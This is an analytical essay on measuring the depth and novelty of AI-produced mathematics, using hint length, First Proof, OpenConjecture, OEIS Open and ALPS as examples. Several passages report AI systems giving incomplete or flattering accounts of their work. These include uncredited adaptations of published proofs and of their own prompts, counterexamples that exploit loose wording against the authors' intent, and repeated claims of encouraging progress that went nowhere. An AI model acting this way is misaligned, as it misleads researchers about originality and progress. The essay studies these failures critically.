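| Guess, work out what went wrong, and guess again | Change a graph to remove the defect that ruled it out | Sense of direction |
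| Build the object in stages, meeting one easy condition at each | Write a decimal whose nth digit differs from the nth digit of the nth number on a list | Breadth and speed |
| Pick an object at random | Gluskin's shapes | Breadth and speed, unless the probabilities need a new idea |
| Show that almost every object works | Almost no real number solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients | Breadth and speed |

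The three methods that need a sense of direction depend on judging, partway through, whether an approach is making progress. Combining standard examples probably relies partly on many attempts and partly on judgement, because a model can quickly try every pair from a list of known parts, but the number of combinations grows rapidly with each further step.

### Pruning the tree

Gowers describes the search for a proof or an example as a tree, in which each choice leads to further choices. If there are 10 options at each of 12 steps, there are 10¹² paths. Someone who can reliably narrow each choice to three options has only about 530,000 paths to consider. As problems get deeper, speed helps much less than narrowing the options, because a machine that is a thousand times faster can search only three steps further down the full tree.

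He hypothesizes that models succeed by exploring many paths that a person would dismiss, while people use what he calls a "nose" for progress to decide which paths to rule out. If so, models should do best on problems that can be solved by trying many fairly standard ideas until one happens to work. People would keep an edge on problems with too many paths to search without ruling out most of them.

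Part of Gowers's evidence is that experts were often amazed by a result, then decided that a suitable specialist could have found it with one small hint. The rest comes from his own conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro, which often suggested approaches that looked much less promising after careful thought. It would also report that it had reduced the question to a narrower one, which sounded encouraging until it had happened five times without obvious progress. Gowers presents these as one user's impressions.

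Gowers gives two reasons why models might not acquire this judgement automatically. Published proofs are tidied up, so they contain few examples of promising and unpromising directions. A system that has enough compute for a huge search also has little need to prune it. The first reason is weaker for models trained with verifiable rewards, since they also learn by attempting problems. But a reward for the final answer alone is the same whether the model reached it after two dead ends or two thousand. Gowers suggests penalising both dead ends and answers taken from the literature during training.

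### Measuring depth by the length of a hint

In the paper by Alon and colleagues, Gowers calls his measure of depth "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". It came out of discussions with Jacob Loader, Marco dos Santos and Anand Tadipatri. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program prints them, but a million random digits usually need a program about as long as the digits themselves. Gowers replaces the computer with an expert and measures the length, in bits (zeros and ones), of the shortest hint from which the expert could reconstruct the proof.

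Counting bits alone is not enough, because an expert without a k-bit hint can try all 2ᵏ possible hints. Gowers therefore suggests a cost of

2ᵏ + t

where t is the time the expert needs to reconstruct the proof with the hint. Suppose that considering a hint takes an hour, and that an unaided expert would need a million hours. With a 10-bit hint the expert needs 200 hours, so the cost is 1,024 + 200 = 1,224. With a 20-bit hint the expert needs only 5 hours, but the cost is 1,048,581. The 10-bit hint gives the lowest cost of the three, so the depth of the proof is 1,224.

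This still leaves out the time spent following wrong hints. If it takes 200 hours to see that a hint leads nowhere, trying all 1,024 would take 204,800 hours. Gowers acknowledges the problem and thinks the formula can be adjusted for it.

The measure must also account for surprise, because a short hint can point somewhere no expert would look. Gowers gives no formula for this, but information theory has a standard one. A hint that the expert beforehand thought had probability p of being right carries log₂(1/p) bits. A hint with a 50% chance carries 1 bit, and one with a 1% chance carries about 6.6 bits.

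With this correction, 2ᵏ equals 1/p, the average number of independent draws per success in the cost formula for generating and checking. Hint length and number of attempts therefore measure the same thing. A thousand attempts can make up for about 10 bits of missing judgement, and a million for about 20.

### Three hints for the unit distance problem

Gowers tried the measure on the unit distance counterexample. He imagined the hints as parts of an exam question that leads an expert through the proof.

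**"Look for a counterexample"** would take one bit in a book of general-purpose hints, with "look for a proof" as the alternative. It was worth more here because most experts believed the conjecture. Gowers had thought about the problem a little and never considered disproving it. One reason was the related problem of finding the fewest different distances that n points can have. If n points have only m different distances, some distance must occur at least n(n − 1)/(2m) times, so the unit distance conjecture would imply that m is nearly as large as n. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had already proved that m is at least of order n/log n. This suggested to Gowers that the unit distance conjecture would eventually be proved too, although a false conjecture can also have true consequences.

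The advice to generalise the best known construction is so common that its code would be very short. Erdős's grid consists of Gaussian integers, so a natural generalisation replaces them with the integers of a larger number field. Gowers thinks an expert would get that far without further help.

Sawin's hint to Gowers was to **let the degree grow and keep the primes small**. Sawin thought this would allow substantial progress without reducing the rest to an exercise. The hint is much more specific than the other two, but number fields are already in use by this stage, so part of it could be a general instruction to let the construction vary instead of keeping it fixed.

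Gowers puts no numbers on the hints but thinks their total length is fairly short, even allowing for surprise. For illustration, suppose an expert had given three hints chances of 1 in 100, 1 in 8 and 1 in 1,000. Their combined chance is 1 in 800,000, or about 20 bits. A proposer that gave them chances of 1 in 4, 1 in 2 and 1 in 100 would need about 800 attempts instead of 800,000.

Gowers uses Guth and Katz's proof as a comparison. His hunch is that the hints needed to find it would be quite a bit longer, because it uses several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. The proof turns equal distances in the plane into crossing lines in three-dimensional space, then divides that space with a surface defined by a polynomial. The length of the hints also depends on when they are written, since György Elekes and Micha Sharir had published the step from distances to lines before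 Guth and Katz used it.

This comparison explains a reaction that Gowers describes in the same comments. He first misheard the news and thought a model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening considering that it might soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved the next morning to learn that the result was a counterexample. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky, though he did not claim that this had happened.

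### Difficulties with hint length

Hints are easier to write after reading the solution. Anyone who knows that the degree should grow can describe that step as a small change to Erdős's grid, but it had discouraged Tsimerman. A fair test would need experts who have not seen the answer, and few remain once a result is famous.

The hints an expert needs also depend on their field. A specialist in towers of number fields would need much less help with the last step than a specialist in the geometry of points and lines, who might never have encountered such towers. Gowers could not judge where an expert would get stuck after the second hint, so he asked Sawin. He notes that motivation and the trade-off between a longer hint and more time also matter.

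The length of a hint also depends on the choice of hint book. In ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, changing the programming language changes every length by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for long data. But a 20-bit hint is so short that a different book could easily double or halve its length.

A model may already have the hint from its training data. Gowers points out that when a model produces what looks like a deep idea, nobody can be sure it did not adapt an argument from the literature. Many of the ideas for the unit distance problem had been published, so a general hint to look them up might have been enough. He suggests testing weaker models that have had limited access to mathematical literature on a carefully designed set of problems, to see what the problems they solve have in common.

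Such models could also replace the human expert in the measure. If a model solved a problem in 1 in 1,000 runs without a hint and 1 in 8 with it, the hint would give the model log₂(125), or about 7 bits. This avoids hindsight if the model's training data predate the solution, but it measures depth for that model rather than for people.

The model's reasoning can also provide evidence. Shankar read its reasoning on the unit distance problem and saw it run quickly through a vast array of ideas, then work quite methodically towards the proof once it reached the crucial one. This looks like a broad search followed by judgement, because a system with no sense of direction would have had no reason to stay with that idea.

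### Erdős problem 1196

A proof from April 2026 already showed that models can do more than find examples, and Gowers never claimed otherwise. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro proved a statement of Erdős about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers above 1, such as the primes, in which no member divides another. The statement, Problem 1196 on Bloom's list, is that if every member of a primitive set is at least x, the sum of 1/(a log a) over all members a is at most 1 plus a term that shrinks to zero as x grows.

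The argument amounts to a random walk down through divisors. If a power of a prime p divides n, the walk divides n by that power with probability log p/log n. From 12, it moves to 6 (dividing by 2) or 3 (dividing by 4) with probability 28% each, and to 4 (dividing by 3) with probability 44%. These add up to 100% because log 12 = log 2 + log 2 + log 3.

Every step leads to a divisor, so a walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities of visiting each member therefore add up to at most 1. If the walk starts from a suitably chosen random large number, its chance of visiting a member a is close to 1/(a log a), and the bound follows.

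The method surprised specialists, although the identity behind the probabilities is in textbooks. By Gowers's measure the hint is short, since "walk at random down the divisors, with these probabilities" nearly gives the proof away, and most of the hint's value comes from surprise. Trying standard methods faster than people could would not easily explain a result like this, but the model could still have found it by trying a great many unlikely combinations.

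### What happened after August

In August, Gowers also argued that models could not yet be better than people at every aspect of mathematics, because their speed would then have produced a flood of results. OpenAI released such a flood eight weeks later, on 6 October. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, counts 372 results in 719 files.

This weakens his argument, but it doesn't show that models had overtaken people at everything. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, finds "tremendous ideas" in the release but says that it barely touched the central problems of the Langlands program, a network of conjectures linking number theory to symmetry. A lack of pruning could be one explanation, but the program may also be harder.

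Depth is difficult to judge from the papers. Huiberts says that OpenAI did not properly attribute its ideas, and expects anyone who proves a theorem to explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. An expert would need the same information to write a list of hints.

The famous results were still mostly examples through the autumn, including the fluid flows, the polyhedra and the operator without invariant subspaces. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to classify. It establishes a general statement, but most of the work went into building a procedure, so by Gowers's reasoning about Gluskin it has much in common with an example.

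The Riemann hypothesis is a theorem. It is equivalent to the statement that, for every x from 2,657 upwards, the more accurate version of Gauss's estimate for the number of primes up to x is off by less than √x × log x/(8π). At a million, this limit is about 550, and the estimate is about 130 too high. On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude. According to Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, also covers a broader version of the hypothesis, and had passed the checks of the organisations responsible for Lean by the next day.

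The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the strongest evidence against the idea that models succeed only on problems that an example can settle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that people could reasonably ask whether AI's earlier successes were on famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The proof answers that worry, because the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people had most often named in advance. However, naming a problem in advance does not limit the number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) mentions an attempt by Claude that Anthropic had already published in August.

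Nobody yet knows how deep the proof is. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A proof's length sets only an upper limit on the length of its hint. The four-colour theorem, for example, needed a long computer check, but a short instruction describes that check. This proof's seventeen million lines could contain a few powerful ideas surrounded by routine work, or thousands of separate steps that each had to be found.

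It is also unclear whose judgement guided the search. McBurnett quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which leaves open who set the direction earlier.

In September, before the October release and the Riemann proof, Gowers (2026) conceded in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that language models could now clearly prove interesting theorems without insights into how people do it. His group had tried to use such insights to make computers prove theorems. He called this swallowing the "bitter lesson", after an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. Gowers has had early access to OpenAI's models but says the company has never paid him. His concession is compatible with his August hypothesis, since a system can prove a theorem without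 pruning the way a person does.

In August Gowers said he would be convinced that models had cleared this hurdle if one produced a proof as surprising to him as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. Before 2016, the best upper bounds on the size of cap sets in n dimensions grew almost as fast as 3ⁿ. A short argument with polynomials reduced the growth factor to about 2.755. The method was unlike anything Gowers had considered, and other mathematicians quickly applied it to other problems. The Riemann proof settles a far more famous question, but it has not yet given mathematicians a method they can reuse.

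## Whether a result is new and how many attempts it took

Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't show whether the idea was in the model's training data or how many runs failed before one succeeded. Gowers's hint length depends on both, because a model doesn't need a hint if it has already seen the idea or gets enough attempts. Researchers have therefore begun to test models on problems with unpublished solutions, and to run them on whole sets of open problems and count the failures.

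### Hidden training data

The mathematician Elchanan Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argues that claims of discovery by AI do not yet meet the philosopher Karl Popper's standard for a scientific statement, which is that evidence could show it to be false. Mossel gives several reasons:

- Companies keep much of their training data private, and the public has no tool for searching it. Even a search tool might miss an idea that appears in another language or a different formulation.
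- Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment.
- Announcements usually leave out the prompts, so readers cannot tell how much of the idea came from the researchers.
- Researchers rarely report failed attempts, or what the same people could have achieved with the same resources but without AI.

Mossel praises the choice of problems and the time limit in the tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. But the researchers did not publish every prompt and failure or the total amount of computing used, and nobody outside Google can check whether the training data contained the solutions.

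One earlier paper containing the idea is enough to refute a claim of novelty, and anyone can look for one, so it goes too far to say that nobody can refute such announcements. But failing to find one proves little, just as 40 primes in a row proved little about Euler's formula. Private training data makes this worse, because a model may have learned from texts that its critics cannot see.

### Ten Erdős problems with published solutions

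In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed them as open, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The model had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom did not know about. Weil deleted the post, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called the episode embarrassing (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

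Refuting the claim was easy because GPT-5 had found the published papers. It would have been much harder if the model had rewritten the same proofs from memory without naming a source. A problem listed as "open" is only one for which the person who keeps the list knows of no solution. Finding a forgotten solution is useful, but credit for the solution belongs to whoever wrote the paper.

### Problems whose solutions nobody has published

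First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, avoids this trap by using problems that its contributors have solved but not yet published. *First Proof* (2026) introduced the first ten, with the answers posted online in encrypted form. Two more batches followed.

| | First batch | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
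| Who ran the systems | Participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Systems tested | Open to anyone | 4 | 5 |
| Problems that at least one system solved | No formal grading | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The first batch showed why the organisers needed to run the tests themselves. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that for some problems people picked the best of a few attempts for the company to present. According to Scientific American, some outside entries seemed to come from week-long dialogues between people and models, which the rules did not allow. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, say that they "AI-solved" two of the ten problems, and their first lesson is that one prompt is not enough. Nobody could work out the number of attempts per success from entries like these.

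For the second batch, each system had 24 hours and no human help. About 30 expert referees graded the answers without knowing which system wrote each one. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems that show different ways a correct answer can relate to earlier work.

Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz, who had proved that a strip of paper must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. Schwartz restated the question for a strip of triangles that stretch in some directions and shrink in others, so that no system could answer by citing the theorem. Schwartz wrote beforehand that a correct solution unlike the published one would be wildly impressive.

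Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's published proof to the new setting. One followed parts of his paper line by line, down to the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues say a journal would have treated this as plagiarism by a human author. But the second half of that answer contained a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees, so one answer can contain both borrowed and new work.

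In Problem 3, weights that add up to 1 are each included in a sum independently with probability p. The problem is to find every p for which the sum is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. This fails at p = 0.4 because, with three equal weights, the sum reaches 0.4 only if at least two are included, which happens 35.2% of the time.

The contributors' main idea was to connect this to an almost 40-year-old conjecture about sets of numbers with a non-negative sum. Known results on that conjecture then gave the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. A system called ProofCouncil missed the connection, although its own criterion was a lightly reworded case of the old conjecture. But it proved the inequality for p = 2/k, for every whole number k from 6 upwards, by an argument the referees considered new. The "encyclopaedic knowledge" account of these models would predict the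 reverse, that the system would find the link to the literature but contribute nothing original.

Problem 5 concerns a randomly shaken string that also gets a push wherever its height is zero. One system proved that the string can have at most one long-run statistical pattern, using a method that differed from the contributors' and impressed the referees. The contributors had needed four to five weeks. Human effort was a poor guide to how difficult a problem was for the systems, though. None made substantial progress on Problem 4, which had taken Larry Guth about two weeks of part-time work.

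The grades mostly measure correctness. Under the rules, a comprehensible and correct solution could not be graded below "minor revisions", however bad its citations were. Referees found missing or wrong references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions, including all twelve answers to Problems 3, 5 and 9. On these problems, some systems produced arguments unlike the human proof, but those arguments may still follow a source that the system did not cite.

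Citations had improved by the third batch. First Proof (2026) reports that referees judged them adequate in 4 of the 10 solutions by GPT-6 Astra and in 7 of the 10 by a new version of ProofCouncil, which runs on Astra and other models. With its extra attempts and checking, ProofCouncil solved nine problems for $1,888, about 52 times the $36 cost of Astra alone, which solved seven.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that three of the five systems had web search on, so they could look up published lemmas during the test. The design still ensures that a system cannot find the finished solution online, but it does not ensure that the ingredients of a solution are new.

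First Proof's scores are also not typical success rates. Before choosing the second batch, the organisers tried the candidate problems on several models and dropped two because an AI system had found a short way to solve them from published results. The models solved none of the ten that remained. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) also advises against combining the second and third batches into one rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

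### Credit for the ingredients

The unit distance counterexample, which addresses a famous problem, raised the same question about ingredients. Alon and colleagues trace its crucial ideas, "at least in retrospect", to earlier mathematicians, including Ellenberg and Venkatesh. The qualification matters because two arguments can share an idea without one being derived from the other. But OpenAI's original paper did not properly credit this earlier work, as Melanie Matchett Wood complained, so readers could not easily separate the new step from the old ones.

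Referees made a similar complaint about Problem 1 in First Proof's second batch, a question in computability theory. Two of the answers that passed did not cite similar published arguments, including work by the mathematician Turetsky. Abouzaid and colleagues report that one referee thought it "reasonably likely" that the AI system had known this work, partly because the problem shares keywords with the title of one of Turetsky's papers.

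An expert needs a proof's references to judge how long a hint the proof would have needed. A model may still have omitted a citation without copying, and the remaining steps may not be original even when the list of references is complete.

### The unit distance idea without internet access

A later experiment tested whether another company's model could reach the idea behind OpenAI's unit distance proof. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that runs many copies of a language model. Some copies propose strategies, others look for flaws in them, and others merge the surviving ideas with the criticisms attached. After OpenAI's announcement, the team ran the system on the unit distance problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro and no internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft that, like OpenAI's proof, was built on towers of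 number fields.

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, according to *OEIS Open*, three months before OpenAI announced its result. The model cannot have learned the solution from that announcement unless Google later updated it under the same name. Its training data very probably included earlier papers on towers of number fields, so the experiment is evidence that a model can combine these ideas without having seen them combined.

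The evidence is limited because the researchers already knew that the conjecture was false and that number fields would refute it. They could therefore recognise a promising run, and such knowledge can easily enter a prompt. Lin and colleagues describe the draft as "pursuing" a bound, which is weaker than saying it proves one.

The rediscovery is also a poor example of a single good guess. On open problems, the system sometimes started a round of exploration with slightly more than 100 proposals. At that size, 15 rounds would mean over 1,500 proposals, although the later ones built on the earlier ones. The rediscovery shows that a large, organised search can find the idea, but one reported success does not show how often it would.

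### Two hundred random conjectures

Adamczewski and Bloom call the successes that companies choose to announce "a numerator without a denominator". In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) supply a known denominator by choosing conjectures at random. Their dataset, OpenConjecture, collects conjectures from recent mathematical preprints. They used language models to remove statements that someone had already settled or that the preprints mentioned only as background, which left 1,924 conjectures. They then drew 200 of the remaining papers at random and one conjecture from each.

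OpenAI's models attempted the 200 conjectures in three passes. In the first pass, the model received the whole paper, web search and an instruction to make a sustained attempt. A stronger model then received the unresolved conjectures and the earlier attempts. Jenne and colleagues turned off web search after the first pass because some answers seemed to focus on reviewing the literature.

| Pass | Model | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples proposed | Proofs proposed | Share resolved | Median cost |
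|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 41% | $0.97 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 22% | $0.41 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 18% | $1.71 |

The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A fresh copy of the same model reviewed each one and accepted 84%, or about 105. Such a reviewer is likely to miss the same errors as the solver, and no expert checked the answers. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading these figures as rates of newly solved open problems.

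They also asked the reviewing model how original each accepted counterexample was. It judged about 60% of those from the first two passes to be off-the-shelf examples that a specialist would routinely try, and the rest to be standard constructions. It judged five of the six from the third pass to be non-trivial modifications of known objects. It rated none of the counterexamples "genuinely novel", though that was an option.

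Some counterexamples relied on loose wording, although the prompt had asked the model to follow the authors' intention. One answer refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has a single element. Another offered a graph with one point and called it a "literal counterexample". Several answers ended by suggesting a small change to the conjecture that would rule out the counterexample, and the changed version was probably what the authors had meant. These counterexamples resemble the use of 0 to refute a careless Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, because they expose a flaw in the wording but leave the mathematical question open.

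Familiar examples disproved many of the conjectures, but authors often publish conjectures that they have hardly tested or on which they expect quick progress. A high success rate on such a sample may mostly reflect how little time anyone had spent on those conjectures.

Few answers introduced a new concept. Of the 410 answers from the three passes, including the unresolved ones, 340 contained no definition of the model's own, and neither did 100 of the 125 proposed resolutions. This fits the view that the models mostly recombine existing concepts, but it is weak evidence because a short argument about one conjecture seldom needs a new definition. A fair comparison would count the definitions in human solutions to similar problems.

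Some of the proofs followed almost immediately from known results, and nine concerned conjectures that someone had already settled in a revised or later preprint. In three of those nine, the model still gave an independent argument.

The third pass was also a clean test of attribution, because the researchers knew exactly what was in the model's prompt. Seven of the 11 proofs built on earlier attempts included there, and none of the seven acknowledged them. A model that does not credit text in its own prompt may also fail to credit papers in its training data, so a missing citation is no sign that it worked out an idea alone.

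### How the rate depends on the problems

Other groups have also counted every problem they tried. The table gives the best result from each set.

| Problems | How people chose them | Effort per problem | What confirmed the answers | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenConjecture, 200 | At random from recent papers | Up to three passes | The same model | About 105 (53%) |
| OEIS Open, 492 | Filtered by a language model | $50 | Lean | 147 (30%) |
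| OEIS Open Lite, 100 | At random from the 492 | $200 | Lean | 44 (44%) |
| Bolzano, 420 | Taken from one conference's papers | Four rounds | The papers' authors | 4 (1%) |
| FrontierMath Erdős, 68 | Chosen by Bloom for interest and difficulty | $300 | Lean | 2 (3%) |

*Bolzano* (2026) shows how much a stricter check can change the success rate. The system searched papers from STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, for explicitly stated open problems. It flagged 41 of its 420 answers as promising, but the researchers counted only the four that the papers' authors confirmed, or about 1%. That rate is a minimum, because some of the other 37 may be correct. Even a correct proof may not solve the intended problem if the system extracted it inaccurately.

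The conjectures in *OEIS Open* come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public database. A Google team had asked Gemini to choose 500 interesting but not famous conjectures that suited automatic proof. They used an AI agent to translate these into Lean, and 492 were usable. For each conjecture, the model could submit either a proof or a disproof. It worked on a separate computer with no network access, so it could not tamper with the checker.

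Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures at an average cost of $10 each, excluding failed attempts. If each of the 345 failed attempts used its full $50 budget, the total cost was about $127 per resolved conjecture. Announcements that give only the cost of a successful run also understate the cost of a discovery.

Success rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, so more attempts helped, but with sharply diminishing returns. Access to 476,000 papers made no difference. This suggests that the answers could not simply be looked up in the literature, although the collection stopped in 2022 and the models might have learned its contents in training.

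Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and for 47% the sequence's database entry lists no references. It is therefore unsurprising that the success rate was 30% here and 3% on Bloom's Erdős problems. A success rate depends on both the model and the set of problems, and it doesn't measure how deep any single solution is.

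### Problems that did not exist before the test

ALPS, the benchmark by Xie and colleagues that asks for infinite sets with a given operation, combines the two checks. A program generates new equations on demand, so no model can have memorised the answers, and every attempt counts. The program starts from an equation whose solutions are all known to be infinite, apart from the one-element set, and lengthens it by replacing a variable v with v ◇ w or w ◇ v, where ◇ is the operation.

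Nobody can write out an infinite object, so the solver submits a short list of rules for the operation. A prover checks that the rules imply the equation and that they allow at least two different elements. The second condition is easy to break. OpenAI's o4-mini proposed these two rules:

y ◇ (x ◇ y) = x

x ◇ (z ◇ y) = x ◇ y

By the first rule, any element t equals y ◇ (t ◇ y). The second rule reduces the right side to y ◇ y. Every element therefore equals y ◇ y, so the set has only one element.

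Standard theorem provers settled 91 of 4,141 difficult equations when each got 30 seconds. With twenty times as long, they settled only 23 more, so extra computing time alone helped little. Xie and colleagues then gave three OpenAI models 25 of the equations the provers had not settled, and none produced a valid set of rules. The o3 model made the rules too strong in 23 of its 25 final answers, and o4-mini also made this mistake.

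o3 scored 14% on the proof problems by solving nine of 63 easy ones, which a simple program solves in under five seconds, and it had intermediate equations to help. In a second run under the same settings, it solved only one of those nine. Someone who saw only the first run could easily mistake luck for reliable ability.

The three models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3, date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what systems could do by December 2026. The design is more useful than the scores because it rules out memorised answers. But the answers, like random true equations, can be new without being interesting, since hardly anyone cares about a randomly lengthened equation.

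### What a laboratory would have to publish

Mossel asks for the training code, the searchable training data, the model itself and the full record of prompts and responses that led to a discovery. Companies are unlikely to release all of these, and some are unnecessary. A tool for searching the training data would do much to settle whether it contained a solution, without the company having to release the data. Mossel's list also omits the failed runs needed to calculate a success rate.

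A laboratory that wanted outsiders to judge both novelty and economy of attempts would have to publish:

- the list of all the problems its model tried, with the outcome of each
- the number of runs and the total cost for each problem, including failures, and how it chose which run to publish
- every prompt, and any changes that people made to the answer
- the exact version of the model, the date at which its training data end, and any papers it opened during the run

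Alon and colleagues report that OpenAI's model produced the mathematics of the unit distance result "in one shot", and that people then improved the exposition with the help of Codex, a coding agent. "One shot" rules out a long conversation in which a mathematician steered the model, but it does not give the number of separate runs or of other problems on which the model failed.

Much of this is feasible, because First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) already links to the AI solutions, referee reports, system logs and source code. But First Proof tests only systems that use publicly available models, while many of the famous results of 2026 came from unreleased models. A laboratory could adapt First Proof's method of posting encrypted answers by posting an encrypted list of its target problems before the runs begin and releasing the key afterwards. Readers could then see which problems the model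 had failed to solve.
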